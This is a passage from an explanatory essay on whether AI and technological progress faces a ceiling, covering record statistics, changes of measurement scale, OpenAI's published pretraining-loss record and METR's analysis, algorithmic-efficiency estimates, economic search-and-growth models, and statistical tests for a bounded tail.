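The pattern also fails if the ceiling moves. Wergen reviews a model in which the whole distribution shifts upwards by a fixed amount c with each draw. If the distribution has a finite average, the chance of a record settles at a constant instead of falling towards zero. For uniform draws on a range of length 1 and a small c, this constant is about √(πc/2). If the range shifts by 0.01 percent of its length per draw, a record eventually occurs about once in 80 draws and gains about 0.8 percent of the range on average, and later gains do not shrink. Without the shift, the seventh record would already gain about that little, and the gains would continue to halve. In Wergen's calculations for small shifts, the effect on the chance of a record grows with the number of draws if the distribution has a ceiling, but fades if it has a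 power-law tail. Slow improvement in the underlying distribution therefore disrupts the test most when there is a ceiling, which is what the test is meant to detect.

A distribution that widens has a similar effect. *Records in a changing world* reports that the number of records from a steadily widening uniform distribution grows as the square root of n rather than as ln n. People who know n can compare the number of records with ln n + 0.577, the approximate number expected from independent draws from a fixed distribution, before they interpret the step sizes. Karpathy's agent would fail this check because it found far more improvements than that.

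Records can also stop altogether. According to *Sequences of expected record values* (2019), independent draws keep producing new records forever unless there is a positive probability of drawing the ceiling itself. Rounding creates such a probability. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 100 and a leaderboard rounds them down to whole points. The highest possible score is then 99, which one draw in a hundred reaches, and no later draw can beat it. Before rounding, the first six records gain 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 and 1.6 points on average, and the seventh gains less than a point. The leaderboard would therefore show about six shrinking improvements and then none, although the unrounded scores would still be improving.

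## Does the existence of a ceiling depend on how improvement is measured?

Whether record steps shrink, stay level or grow depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose successive record models on an exam get 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 percent of the questions wrong. In accuracy, the steps are 25, 12.5 and 6.25 points, shrinking as we'd expect below a ceiling. If we count questions per mistake, the same models score 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the steps grow as they would under a Pareto tail. If we count how many times the error rate has halved from 100 percent, they score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the steps are all the same size.

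### How a change of scale removes a ceiling

The general version takes one line. Let s be the shortfall of a draw, and let the chance of a shortfall below s be s^α, as before. Now score each draw by minus the natural logarithm of its shortfall:

$$\Pr(-\ln s>y)=\Pr(s<e^{-y})=e^{-\alpha y}$$

This is an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α, so the new score has no upper limit. If we score each draw by 1/s instead, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), so the scores follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α. The table shows what happens to draws with an α of 4.

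| Score | Class | ξ | Average record step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − s | Weibull, ceiling at 1 | −¼ | Each 0.8 times the one before |
| −ln s | Gumbel, no ceiling | 0 | Always 0.25 |
| 1/s | Fréchet, no ceiling | ¼ | Each 1.33 times the one before |

All three scales rank the draws in the same order, so the same attempts set records on each, and the chance that the next draw beats K earlier ones is still about 1/K. Changing the scale changes only the sizes of the steps, and with them the extreme value index.

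Changing the scale removes a ceiling only if the new scale goes to infinity as results approach the ceiling. Converting seconds to minutes leaves the ceiling in place, and so does squaring the error, although squaring halves α. A change of scale can also give any unbounded measure of progress a ceiling. For example, if y is an unbounded positive score, 1 − e^(−y) ranks the draws identically and never exceeds 1.

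The claim that "AI improvements have a ceiling" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a unit. Any unit is mathematically valid, so the choice needs a separate reason, such as what people pay for or what can hurt them.

### Accuracy and log-odds

Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, but the odds (right answers per wrong answer) and their logarithm have no upper limit. For an accuracy a, the log-odds are ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 0 at 50 percent, 2.2 at 90 percent, 4.6 at 99 percent and 6.9 at 99.9 percent. Near 100 percent accuracy, the log-odds are almost equal to minus the logarithm of the error rate, so they have an exponential tail whenever the error rate has a tail index.

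Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, to the logarithm of the model's training compute, its release period and its developer. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds. For a model that starts at 50 percent, successive tenfold increases would give accuracies of about 69, 83, 91 and 96 percent. The gains in accuracy shrink from 19 points to 4, while every gain in log-odds is 0.79.

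A regression of this kind assumes that the log-odds can rise without limit, but on a real test they may not. If 3 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 97 percent, and its log-odds stop at about 3.5. Taking the logarithm removes a ceiling only if we know exactly where the ceiling is, and a small error in its position matters more as models approach it.

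### Loss and its floor

Developers of language models mostly watch a different number, the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, find the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this value over all the tokens in a text. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

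Lower loss is better, so a ceiling on quality is a floor on the loss. This floor, called the irreducible loss, is usually above zero because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. It is lower for more predictable text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 1.9 in experiments on web text.

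The loss above the floor is the excess loss, and it tends to fall as a power of the training compute C:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-b}$$

where E is the irreducible loss, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/b) times the compute. Take b = 0.15 as an example. The factor is then 2^6.67, or about 100. The answer depends heavily on b: the factor would be about 10 if b were 0.3 and about a million if b were 0.05.

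We can use this formula to express the improvement from a better training method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to rise to match the new method's loss. If the new method lowers the excess loss from e₁ to e₂ at the same compute, the gain is (e₁/e₂)^(1/b).

| Share of the excess loss removed | Compute-equivalent gain, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|
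| 10% | 2 times |
| 50% | 100 times |
| 90% | 4.6 million times |
| 99% | 22 trillion times |

The loss cannot fall below E, but the compute-equivalent gain grows without limit as the excess loss above E approaches zero. If the excess losses of different methods at the same compute had a tail index α, their compute-equivalent gains would follow a Pareto distribution with exponent bα. With α = 5 and b = 0.15, the exponent would be 0.75, which gives a tail so heavy that the average gain is infinite.

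That conclusion requires that methods can get arbitrarily close to the floor with a fixed amount of compute, which is doubtful. A finite training run can presumably learn only some of the patterns in a text, so even the best possible method would leave some excess. If it left a tenth, the largest possible compute-equivalent gain would be 4.6 million. The steps could grow for a long time before that ceiling had any effect.

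### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies seldom publish their models' losses, but OpenAI did in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure that companies could use to set limits on development. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

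METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR plotted each loss against the model's release date, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Before February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for this factor as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

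An approach to the floor should look like the opposite of this. Under the scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the excess falls by the same percentage each time, so the yearly drop in loss keeps shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With a b of 0.15, that growth would remove about 19 percent of the excess each year.

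If the loss falls each year by that percentage of its excess over the floor, the two slopes imply incompatible floors. Before 2026, the drop of 0.022 a year would be 19 percent of an excess of about 0.12. For a loss of 0.9, that puts the floor near 0.78, but OpenAI already has a model below that. The later drop of 0.156 would be 19 percent of an excess of about 0.82, which puts the floor close to zero. Either OpenAI's compute or methods improved unevenly, or the measurements are misleading.

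The fast decline can't continue indefinitely either. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in about five years, which would require a model to predict every token with certainty. The decline has to slow before then, but the record doesn't show whether it will slow at 0.7 or at 0.2. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor on loss among the difficulties with the measure.

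The size of OpenAI's progress, measured in compute, depends on the curve's floor, which is unknown. The table uses b = 0.15 throughout, but refitting the curve with a different floor would also change b.

| Assumed floor | Gain from 0.91 to 0.76 | Further gain from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.65 | 310 times | 190 times |

If the floor is at 0.65, reducing the loss by the next 0.06 is equivalent to almost as large an increase in compute as the last 0.15 reduction. Neither improvement is equivalent to more than about three times the compute if the floor is at zero. Researchers can avoid guessing the floor, within the range of their runs, by training one method at several sizes on the same data and measuring how much compute it needs to reach each loss. OpenAI's chart doesn't allow this because, as Raschka points out, it shows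 dates and not training compute.

The change of slope may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the record shows OpenAI catching up, and its slope is a poor guide to 2027. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) likewise notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more useful.

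The same post raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before has an 11 percent higher loss, for example 1.01 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could have hidden some early progress and made the later acceleration look sharper. The test set was also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

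Anthropic published its own curve in December 2026. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster decline in 2026 in Anthropic's curve, but the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years. The two companies tested their models on different texts, which have different floors, so the curves don't show which company is closer to its limit.

### Improvements without a single size

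A compute-equivalent gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights) or how the network encodes word order. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

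Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, they measured a gain of only 7.9. The gains partly overlap, so the size of each one depends on which changes came before it.

They then trained a range of LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to about 29 million. After they subtracted the floor of 1.9, the transformer's loss fell with a steeper power of compute than the LSTM's. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above it, which takes larger runs. A modern transformer and one with several older components had nearly the same exponent, so the advantage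 of the newer components stayed about the same at every size they tested.

The scaling law shows why different exponents produce a growing gain. Suppose the old method's excess falls as C^(−b₁) and the new method's as C^(−b₂), with b₂ larger. If we ask how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one at compute C, the answer is

$$f(C)\;\propto\;C^{\,1-b_1/b_2}$$

With exponents of 0.12 and 0.15, for example, the gain grows as the fifth root of compute, so a threefold gain at one size becomes a thirtyfold gain in a run 100,000 times larger. Similarly, the saving from a lower exponent for matrix multiplication grows with the size of the matrices.

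Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, adds a factor of 3.7, and its benefit also grows with compute. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total. These estimates depend on extrapolating from runs of around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations to runs many thousands of times larger, so a slight error in either scaling exponent would change them considerably. The small-scale result is more certain. A laboratory that tested these innovations only on small models would have seen modest gains and no sign of a factor in the hundreds.

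When an innovation's gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. If researchers invented nothing after the transformer but compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still rise by about 33 percent a year, using the example exponents above. Algorithmic progress measured against the previous year's transformer, however, would be zero. Gundlach and colleagues make the general point that progress can look exponential relative to one algorithm and absent relative to another.

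Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the problem is small in practice because companies probably compare new methods with their own recent ones every few months, near the sizes they train, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the gains much. This is a guess about internal practice, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it. A reasonable convention would therefore be to state every compute-equivalent gain with the size of the run and the method it replaces.

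Even that convention fails for improvements in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models that combined designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. On that scale, better data was worth a factor of 12 and better model designs a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because the published estimates, which were at most a factor of 3, seemed too uncertain. So the largest source of improvement in one study is missing from the other, and much of the reason is the choice of scale.

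Benchmarks again raise the problem of converting a bounded score into compute. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, the least efficient developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as the most efficient to get the same score. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even after allowing for their release period.

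These factors look very large partly because accuracy responds weakly to compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of accuracy, so a factor of 41 raises a score from 50 percent to 78 percent, or from 90 percent to 97. An improvement from 45 to 55 percent corresponds to a factor of 3.2, while one from 85 to 95 percent corresponds to a factor of 34. Anything that moves a score, such as a developer's decision to train on questions similar to the test, therefore appears as a large difference in efficiency. On a mathematics benchmark, the spread between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186 instead of 41, so the choice of test alone changed the apparent size of the differences more than fourfold.

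### Cost, capability and risk

The compute-equivalent gain at the planned size is the right measure for someone deciding whether to adopt a new training method. Speedruns, in which people compete to train a model to a fixed loss in the least time, use the same kind of scale. But the money saved on one run has a ceiling, which is the run's original cost. On a run that would cost $10 million, a gain of 10 saves $9 million and a gain of 100 saves $9.9 million. The extra factor of ten is worth far more to a developer that spends the same budget on training a better model.

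Neither compute nor loss is enough to measure capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. A ceiling on what pretraining can achieve would therefore not be a ceiling on what the finished model can do.

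The capability measures disagree with one another as well. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in early 2026 in either of two indices that combine many tests, even though OpenAI's loss started falling faster then. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, a skill that raises their index scores but that the loss does not measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress accelerated on other measures at the earlier shift to reasoning models, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

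METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It has no upper limit, and people usually report its growth in multiples, but equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizon can jump suddenly when a model reaches a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

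Which capability scale is best depends on the task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 90 percent, though its accuracy per step is less than one percentage point higher. Log-odds reflect this difference better than per-step accuracy does, but they exaggerate the difference for a single-step job, where the better model succeeds in only nine more cases out of 1,000.

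Risk should be measured by counting harmful events, or by testing for the specific ability that would make them possible. If a filter goes from stopping 99 percent of dangerous requests to stopping 99.9 percent, the number that get through falls from 10,000 in a million to 1,000. That gain is only 0.9 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, it is about the same size as the next improvement, to 99.99 percent, although that would stop only 900 more requests. The 100 that would still get through matter if an attacker needs only one success.

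Loss is harder to connect to harm. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but no formula links a loss to a particular ability. Larsen and colleagues still support limits on loss as one part of a slowdown, but warn that a company could evade them. For example, a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text. Honest companies could also keep improving their models without lowering the loss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed loss has risen 52 percent as fast as at the frontier. If closed models behave similarly, a hard limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

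## Can progress continue without limit when each improvement is bounded?

Lasting progress needs either a distribution without a ceiling or a supply of new distributions to search, and economists have modelled both.

### Kortum's model of growth through search

Research employment in the United States grew sixfold over four decades, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explains this with a search model, whose main results he had derived in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994). In his model, each researcher has ideas at a constant average rate. An idea is a technique for making one of many goods, and its quality is a draw from a distribution that never changes. An idea earns a patent only if it is a record, meaning that it beats every earlier idea for the same good.

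After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, so the number of patents per year is proportional to this year's ideas divided by all past ideas. If research grows by 4 percent a year, that ratio settles at about 4 percent, and each good gets a new patent about once every 25 years. This holds for any continuous distribution, including one with an upper limit, so patents can keep arriving at a steady rate even when there is a ceiling.

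For productivity to grow at a steady rate, a new patent must improve on the old technique by the same percentage on average, however advanced the old technique is. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution makes the size of these percentage improvements independent of the current level. Under that distribution, productivity grows at ξ times the growth rate of research, where ξ is the extreme value index.

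From 1957 to 1989, the number of scientists and engineers in US industrial research grew by 3.6 percent a year, and manufacturing productivity grew by 2.0 percent a year. If research caused all of the productivity growth, ξ would be about 0.55. Statistical studies of research and productivity usually imply a ξ of 0.1 or less. At that level, research added less than 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and most of the growth had other causes.

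Now give the distribution a ceiling x* and a tail index α. The shortfall is proportional to n^(−1/α), so if the number of draws n grows at a rate g, the shortfall shrinks at a rate g/α. The growth rate of the level Z is then

$$\frac{\dot Z}{Z}=\frac{g}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{x^*-Z}{Z}$$

If α is 5, research grows by 3.6 percent a year and the power law holds over most of the range, then productivity grows by 6.5 percent a year at a tenth of the ceiling, 0.72 percent at half and 0.08 percent at nine-tenths. Meanwhile, the number of researchers doubles about every 19 years, and patents arrive as often as before. Under an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling, productivity rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth also falls towards zero, though more slowly.

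Jones shows that thin tails can sustain steady growth if the number of draws grows much faster than exponentially. Suppose each technique is a recipe that either includes or omits each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. If N grows exponentially and researchers can find the best recipe, productivity grows exponentially even when recipe quality follows a normal or exponential distribution. The typical record is then a small percentage improvement, so steady growth needs ever more records per year.

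The two models therefore predict different patent counts. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the constant count that Kortum's model predicts, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Jones takes the rise as evidence for the combinatorial model, but notes that changes in patent law may account for part of it.

But combining ingredients doesn't remove the ceiling. N ingredients give 2^N draws, and the best draw falls short of the ceiling by roughly 2^(−N/α) of the range, so every α extra ingredients halve the shortfall. If α is 5, the best recipe from 50 ingredients is typically about a thousandth of the range below the ceiling, and further ingredients can add at most that thousandth.

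Growth also slows toward zero under a Pareto distribution if the number of researchers stays constant, because each record makes the next one harder to find. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of teaching notes on Kortum's model, restores growth by letting the whole distribution move up in proportion to the current best technique. Researchers who know the latest technique then search near it instead of repeating old ideas. Steady growth no longer needs a Pareto tail in this version, and draws between 0 and 10 percent above the current level would also sustain it.

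### New technologies with new ceilings

Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, models a series of technologies that can each be improved only up to a limit. Young objects to theories in which practice alone improves production forever, because technology often stood still for centuries while people kept producing things. For example, Europeans used a harness that choked their horses until the Avars introduced a better one in the sixth century.

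Young's model orders goods along a line by sophistication s. The labour needed to make one unit can't fall below a floor proportional to e^(−s), so more advanced goods have lower floors. A newly invented good starts far above its floor and at first takes more labour than mature goods. Experience, including experience with other goods, lowers its labour requirement until it reaches the floor, where learning about that good stops.

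Learning and invention therefore depend on each other, because people run out of things to learn without new inventions, and new inventions remain too expensive to sell without learning. If both continue, they settle at the same pace, and the labour needed per unit falls exponentially without limit, even though each good has a minimum labour requirement.

Depending on the costs, one of three things happens:

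- **No invention.** This happens if inventing is expensive, the market is small or people discount the future heavily. With a discount rate of 5 percent, research stops if lowering the floor by a factor of 2.7 would take the entire workforce more than 20 years. Faster learning would not help.
- **Invention limited by learning.** If inventing is cheap, inventors patent goods that nobody can yet make at a reasonable cost. Subsidies for invention then have no effect on long-run growth. Young compares these goods to Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a mechanical computer from about 1832 that required more precise parts than British craftsmen could make.
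- **Both matter.** Between these extremes, cheaper invention and faster learning each raise growth.

A new technology opens a new space to search, but in Young's model this doesn't cause a sudden jump, because the technology starts out worse than the old ones and overtakes them gradually. The steam engine followed this pattern. In 1869, about a century after James Watt's main improvement to it, waterwheels and water turbines still supplied 48 percent of the primary power in US manufacturing.

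The unlimited progress in this model comes from assuming that the line of possible goods never ends and that every step along it lowers the floor by the same factor. If the floors levelled off, progress would stop, just as it does below a single ceiling. Young's historical examples support the claim that learning runs out without inventions, but they don't show that useful inventions never run out.

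### Costs that fall towards zero

A cost can't fall below zero, so the lowest cost found so far behaves like a shortfall. Efficiency, or output per dollar, has no ceiling unless the cost has a floor above zero. Eaton and Kortum (2024), in *Technology and the Global Economy*, show that the two descriptions are equivalent. If efficiency follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the chance that a technique costs less than c is proportional to c^α, and the lowest of many costs follows the ordinary Weibull law. So when efficiency grows without limit, as in Kortum's model, cost approaches zero.

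The same mathematics can explain the learning curve. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an airplane fell as a power of the number built. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a 20 percent fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production as typical across technologies.

*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) derives such a curve from random search. People in a factory try techniques from a fixed population and keep any that lower the cost. If each technique's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lowest cost after t trials is 1/(1+t), the same as the ten-team formula. If the chance of a cost below c is proportional to c^α, the lowest cost falls as t^(−1/α). When trials are proportional to production, a 20 percent fall in cost each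 time production doubles corresponds to an α of about 3.1.

Starting from $100, successive doublings of cumulative production lower the cost to $80, $64 and $51. The savings shrink from $20 to $16 to $13, as they would near a limit, but the natural logarithm of the cost falls by 0.22 each time and can do so forever. If cumulative production grows exponentially, the cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

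Most products need some material and energy, so their cost has a floor above zero. If $10 of the initial $100 is unavoidable and only the remaining $90 follows the learning curve, the first doubling of production lowers the total cost by 18 percent. When production reaches 1,000 times its initial level, another doubling lowers the cost by 10 percent, and at a million times, by 2 percent. Early data would look much like data from a curve that falls to zero.

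There is some evidence of such flattening. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports Muth's argument that cost data for fixed designs eventually level off, as they should if the number of possible techniques is finite. Young cites a study of British steel rails that found no significant learning in the last 25 of 50 years.

By contrast, Basnet and Magee report roughly exponential improvement in 28 technologies whose designs keep changing, at rates between 3 and 65 percent a year. This difference fits Young's idea that new designs restart progress after the gains from learning within an old one run out.

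### When only the best improvement counts

A ceiling on the step has different consequences. Suppose that in each round N searchers each find a gain of between 0 and 10 percent over the current level. Everyone adopts the best one, discards the rest and starts the next round from there. The shortfall formula gives the average gain per round:

$$E[G]=10\%\times\left[1-\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac1\alpha\right)\frac{\Gamma(N+1)}{\Gamma\!\left(N+1+\tfrac1\alpha\right)}\right]$$

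If α is 2, a single searcher has a 25 percent chance of a gain above 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of one above 9 percent.

| Searchers | Average gain per round | Rounds until the average level doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 21.1 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.7% | 7.5 |
| No limit | 10% | 7.3 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 searchers shortens the doubling time by only about a quarter, and adding even more could shorten it by at most another 3 percent.

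Shorter rounds help much more. Suppose a group can test 1,000 ideas a year. If it tests them all in one round, the level rises by 10 percent on average. If it splits them into four rounds of 250, the level rises by 43 percent, and with ten rounds of 100 it rises by 139 percent. The best idea from a smaller round is slightly worse, but the group gets to build on more of these best ideas.

Each round usually has a minimum length, because people have to finish a test before they can build on its result. If that takes a month, the level can rise at most 3.1-fold a year, however many searchers there are. So a ceiling on each step and a minimum round length together limit the speed of progress, but not the level it can eventually reach.

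These calculations assume that every round offers new gains of up to 10 percent. If the largest available gain halved each round, the total improvement could never exceed about 21 percent.

### When improvements combine

If all N gains combine by multiplying, the level rises much faster. With an α of 2, each searcher's gain averages 3.3 percent. In one round, 10 searchers then raise the level by 39 percent, compared with 7.3 percent when only the best gain counts, and 100 searchers raise it about 27-fold. Each additional searcher raises the level by the same average percentage.

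A hundred improvements are unlikely to all be compatible, so a more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a system has ten parts, each part can use only one new design per round, and gains in different parts multiply. If 1,000 searchers split up evenly, each part gets the best of 100 designs, and the system improves by 139 percent in one round. Ten successive rounds with 100 searchers each would produce the same gain, because improving ten parts at once has the same effect as improving one part ten times. No number of searchers could improve the system by more than 159 percent in a round. The number of searchers a project can usefully employ therefore depends on how many parts they can improve separately.

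The costs and running times of individual parts usually add, which weakens the effect. If each of ten parts takes a tenth of a program's running time, making one part 10 percent faster saves only about 1 percent of the total.

Parts may also interact. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, changing one part alters the costs of d parts, including its own. Each attempt draws new costs for all d parts at random, and the designer accepts them only if their sum falls. A much lower sum requires low draws for all d parts, so the chance of a sum below a small c is proportional to c^(αd). The tail index is effectively αd, so the cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(αd)).

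With an α of 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if the parts are independent, 8 times as many if each change affects three parts, and 1,024 times as many if it affects ten. The total number of parts affects how long the decline takes to get going, but not its exponent.

If parts differ in how many others they affect, the part that is hardest to improve eventually determines the pace of improvement. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts, 50,000 times each. When one part was the bottleneck, costs stayed level for long periods, then dropped suddenly, because improvements to that part were rare but large. When four parts were equally slow to improve, costs fell steadily.

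The simulated designers tried changes blindly, and McNerney and colleagues note that people who understand a technology should do better. The model predicts that technologies with more interactions improve more slowly, but testing this requires either measuring α separately or assuming that it is similar across technologies.

### Which assumptions fit AI research?

AI research contains both kinds of improvement. Alternatives for the same component mostly replace each other. For example, a developer who tests 100 learning rates, which set how much a model's weights change at each training step, uses only the best one. Changes to different components, such as cleaner training data, a better optimizer and faster code, can often be combined.

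Innovations don't combine perfectly, though. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several in one small model, they got about two-thirds of the improvement that the separate gains implied, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is still far more than the best-of-N model would allow.

Design choices can also interact. A new architecture may work best with a different learning rate, so a researcher who changes only the architecture may wrongly reject it. Such interactions make d larger than 1. Researchers can retune the related settings in every test, but each test then takes more compute.

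Karpathy's agent shows how small gains from short rounds can add up. Each attempt took five minutes, and roughly 20 lasting improvements cut training time by 11 percent in total, or about 0.6 percent each. If the agent had tested all 700 changes against the original program and kept only the best, that one change would have had to cut training time by 11 percent to match this result.

Rounds are longer for large models because a full training run can take months. Small experiments can replace some of these runs, but they understate the benefit of innovations that help more as compute grows, like the transformer. If large tests limit the pace of progress, a company gains little by adding agents that propose alternatives for the same component. It gains more by adding compute to run those tests sooner, or agents to work on components nobody else is improving.

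The number of agents can also overstate the number of independent draws, since copies of the same model may propose similar ideas. Jones accounts for duplicated effort by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. If that power were one half, 1,000 agents would count as about 32. In the best-of-N model with an α of 2, this would lower the gain per round only from 9.7 to 8.4 percent, because the additional agents add little. If improvements combine, this duplication would remove most of the benefit of having 1,000 agents.

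Whether any of these processes could continue indefinitely depends on whether new gains keep appearing at the same size. The agent's two-day run was too short to show whether they do.

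## Can a sample of improvements reveal whether a ceiling exists?

A search of 10,000 draws sets about ten records on average, but it also yields hundreds of other good results. The tail index α determines both the size of record steps and how quickly good results thin out towards the top. The standard test for a ceiling therefore uses every result above a chosen threshold, not just the records.

### Fitting the tail

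Suppose we keep only the draws above a threshold u and measure how far each one exceeds it. In the mid-1970s, Guus Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands found that these excesses nearly follow a single family of distributions, the generalized Pareto distribution. This holds if the threshold is high enough and the original distribution belongs to one of the three classes. The chance that an excess Y is larger than y is

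$$\Pr(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the extreme value index. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential distribution. When ξ is negative, the probability reaches zero at a finite excess, which gives the ceiling:

$$x^*=u-\frac{\sigma}{\xi}=u+\alpha\sigma$$

For example, suppose a team measures the speed-ups from many separate changes to a program and keeps those above 1 percent. If it estimates σ at 2 percentage points and ξ at −0.25, then α is 4 and the implied ceiling is 1 + 2/0.25, or 9 percent.

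Under this distribution, about 6 of every 100 speed-ups exceed 5 percent, compared with about 8 under an exponential distribution with the same average. Above 7 percent, the expected numbers are 0.4 under this distribution and 2.4 under the exponential. In a sample of 100, the evidence for a ceiling from the largest values is therefore the absence of about two large speed-ups.

The usual test fits the data twice, once with ξ free to vary and once with ξ fixed at zero, and compares how probable the data are under each fit. In large samples, twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time if ξ is zero. For small samples, Beisel and colleagues replace this cutoff with a simulation in which they generate many exponential samples of the same size, run the test on each, and count how often chance produces a difference as large as the one in the real data.

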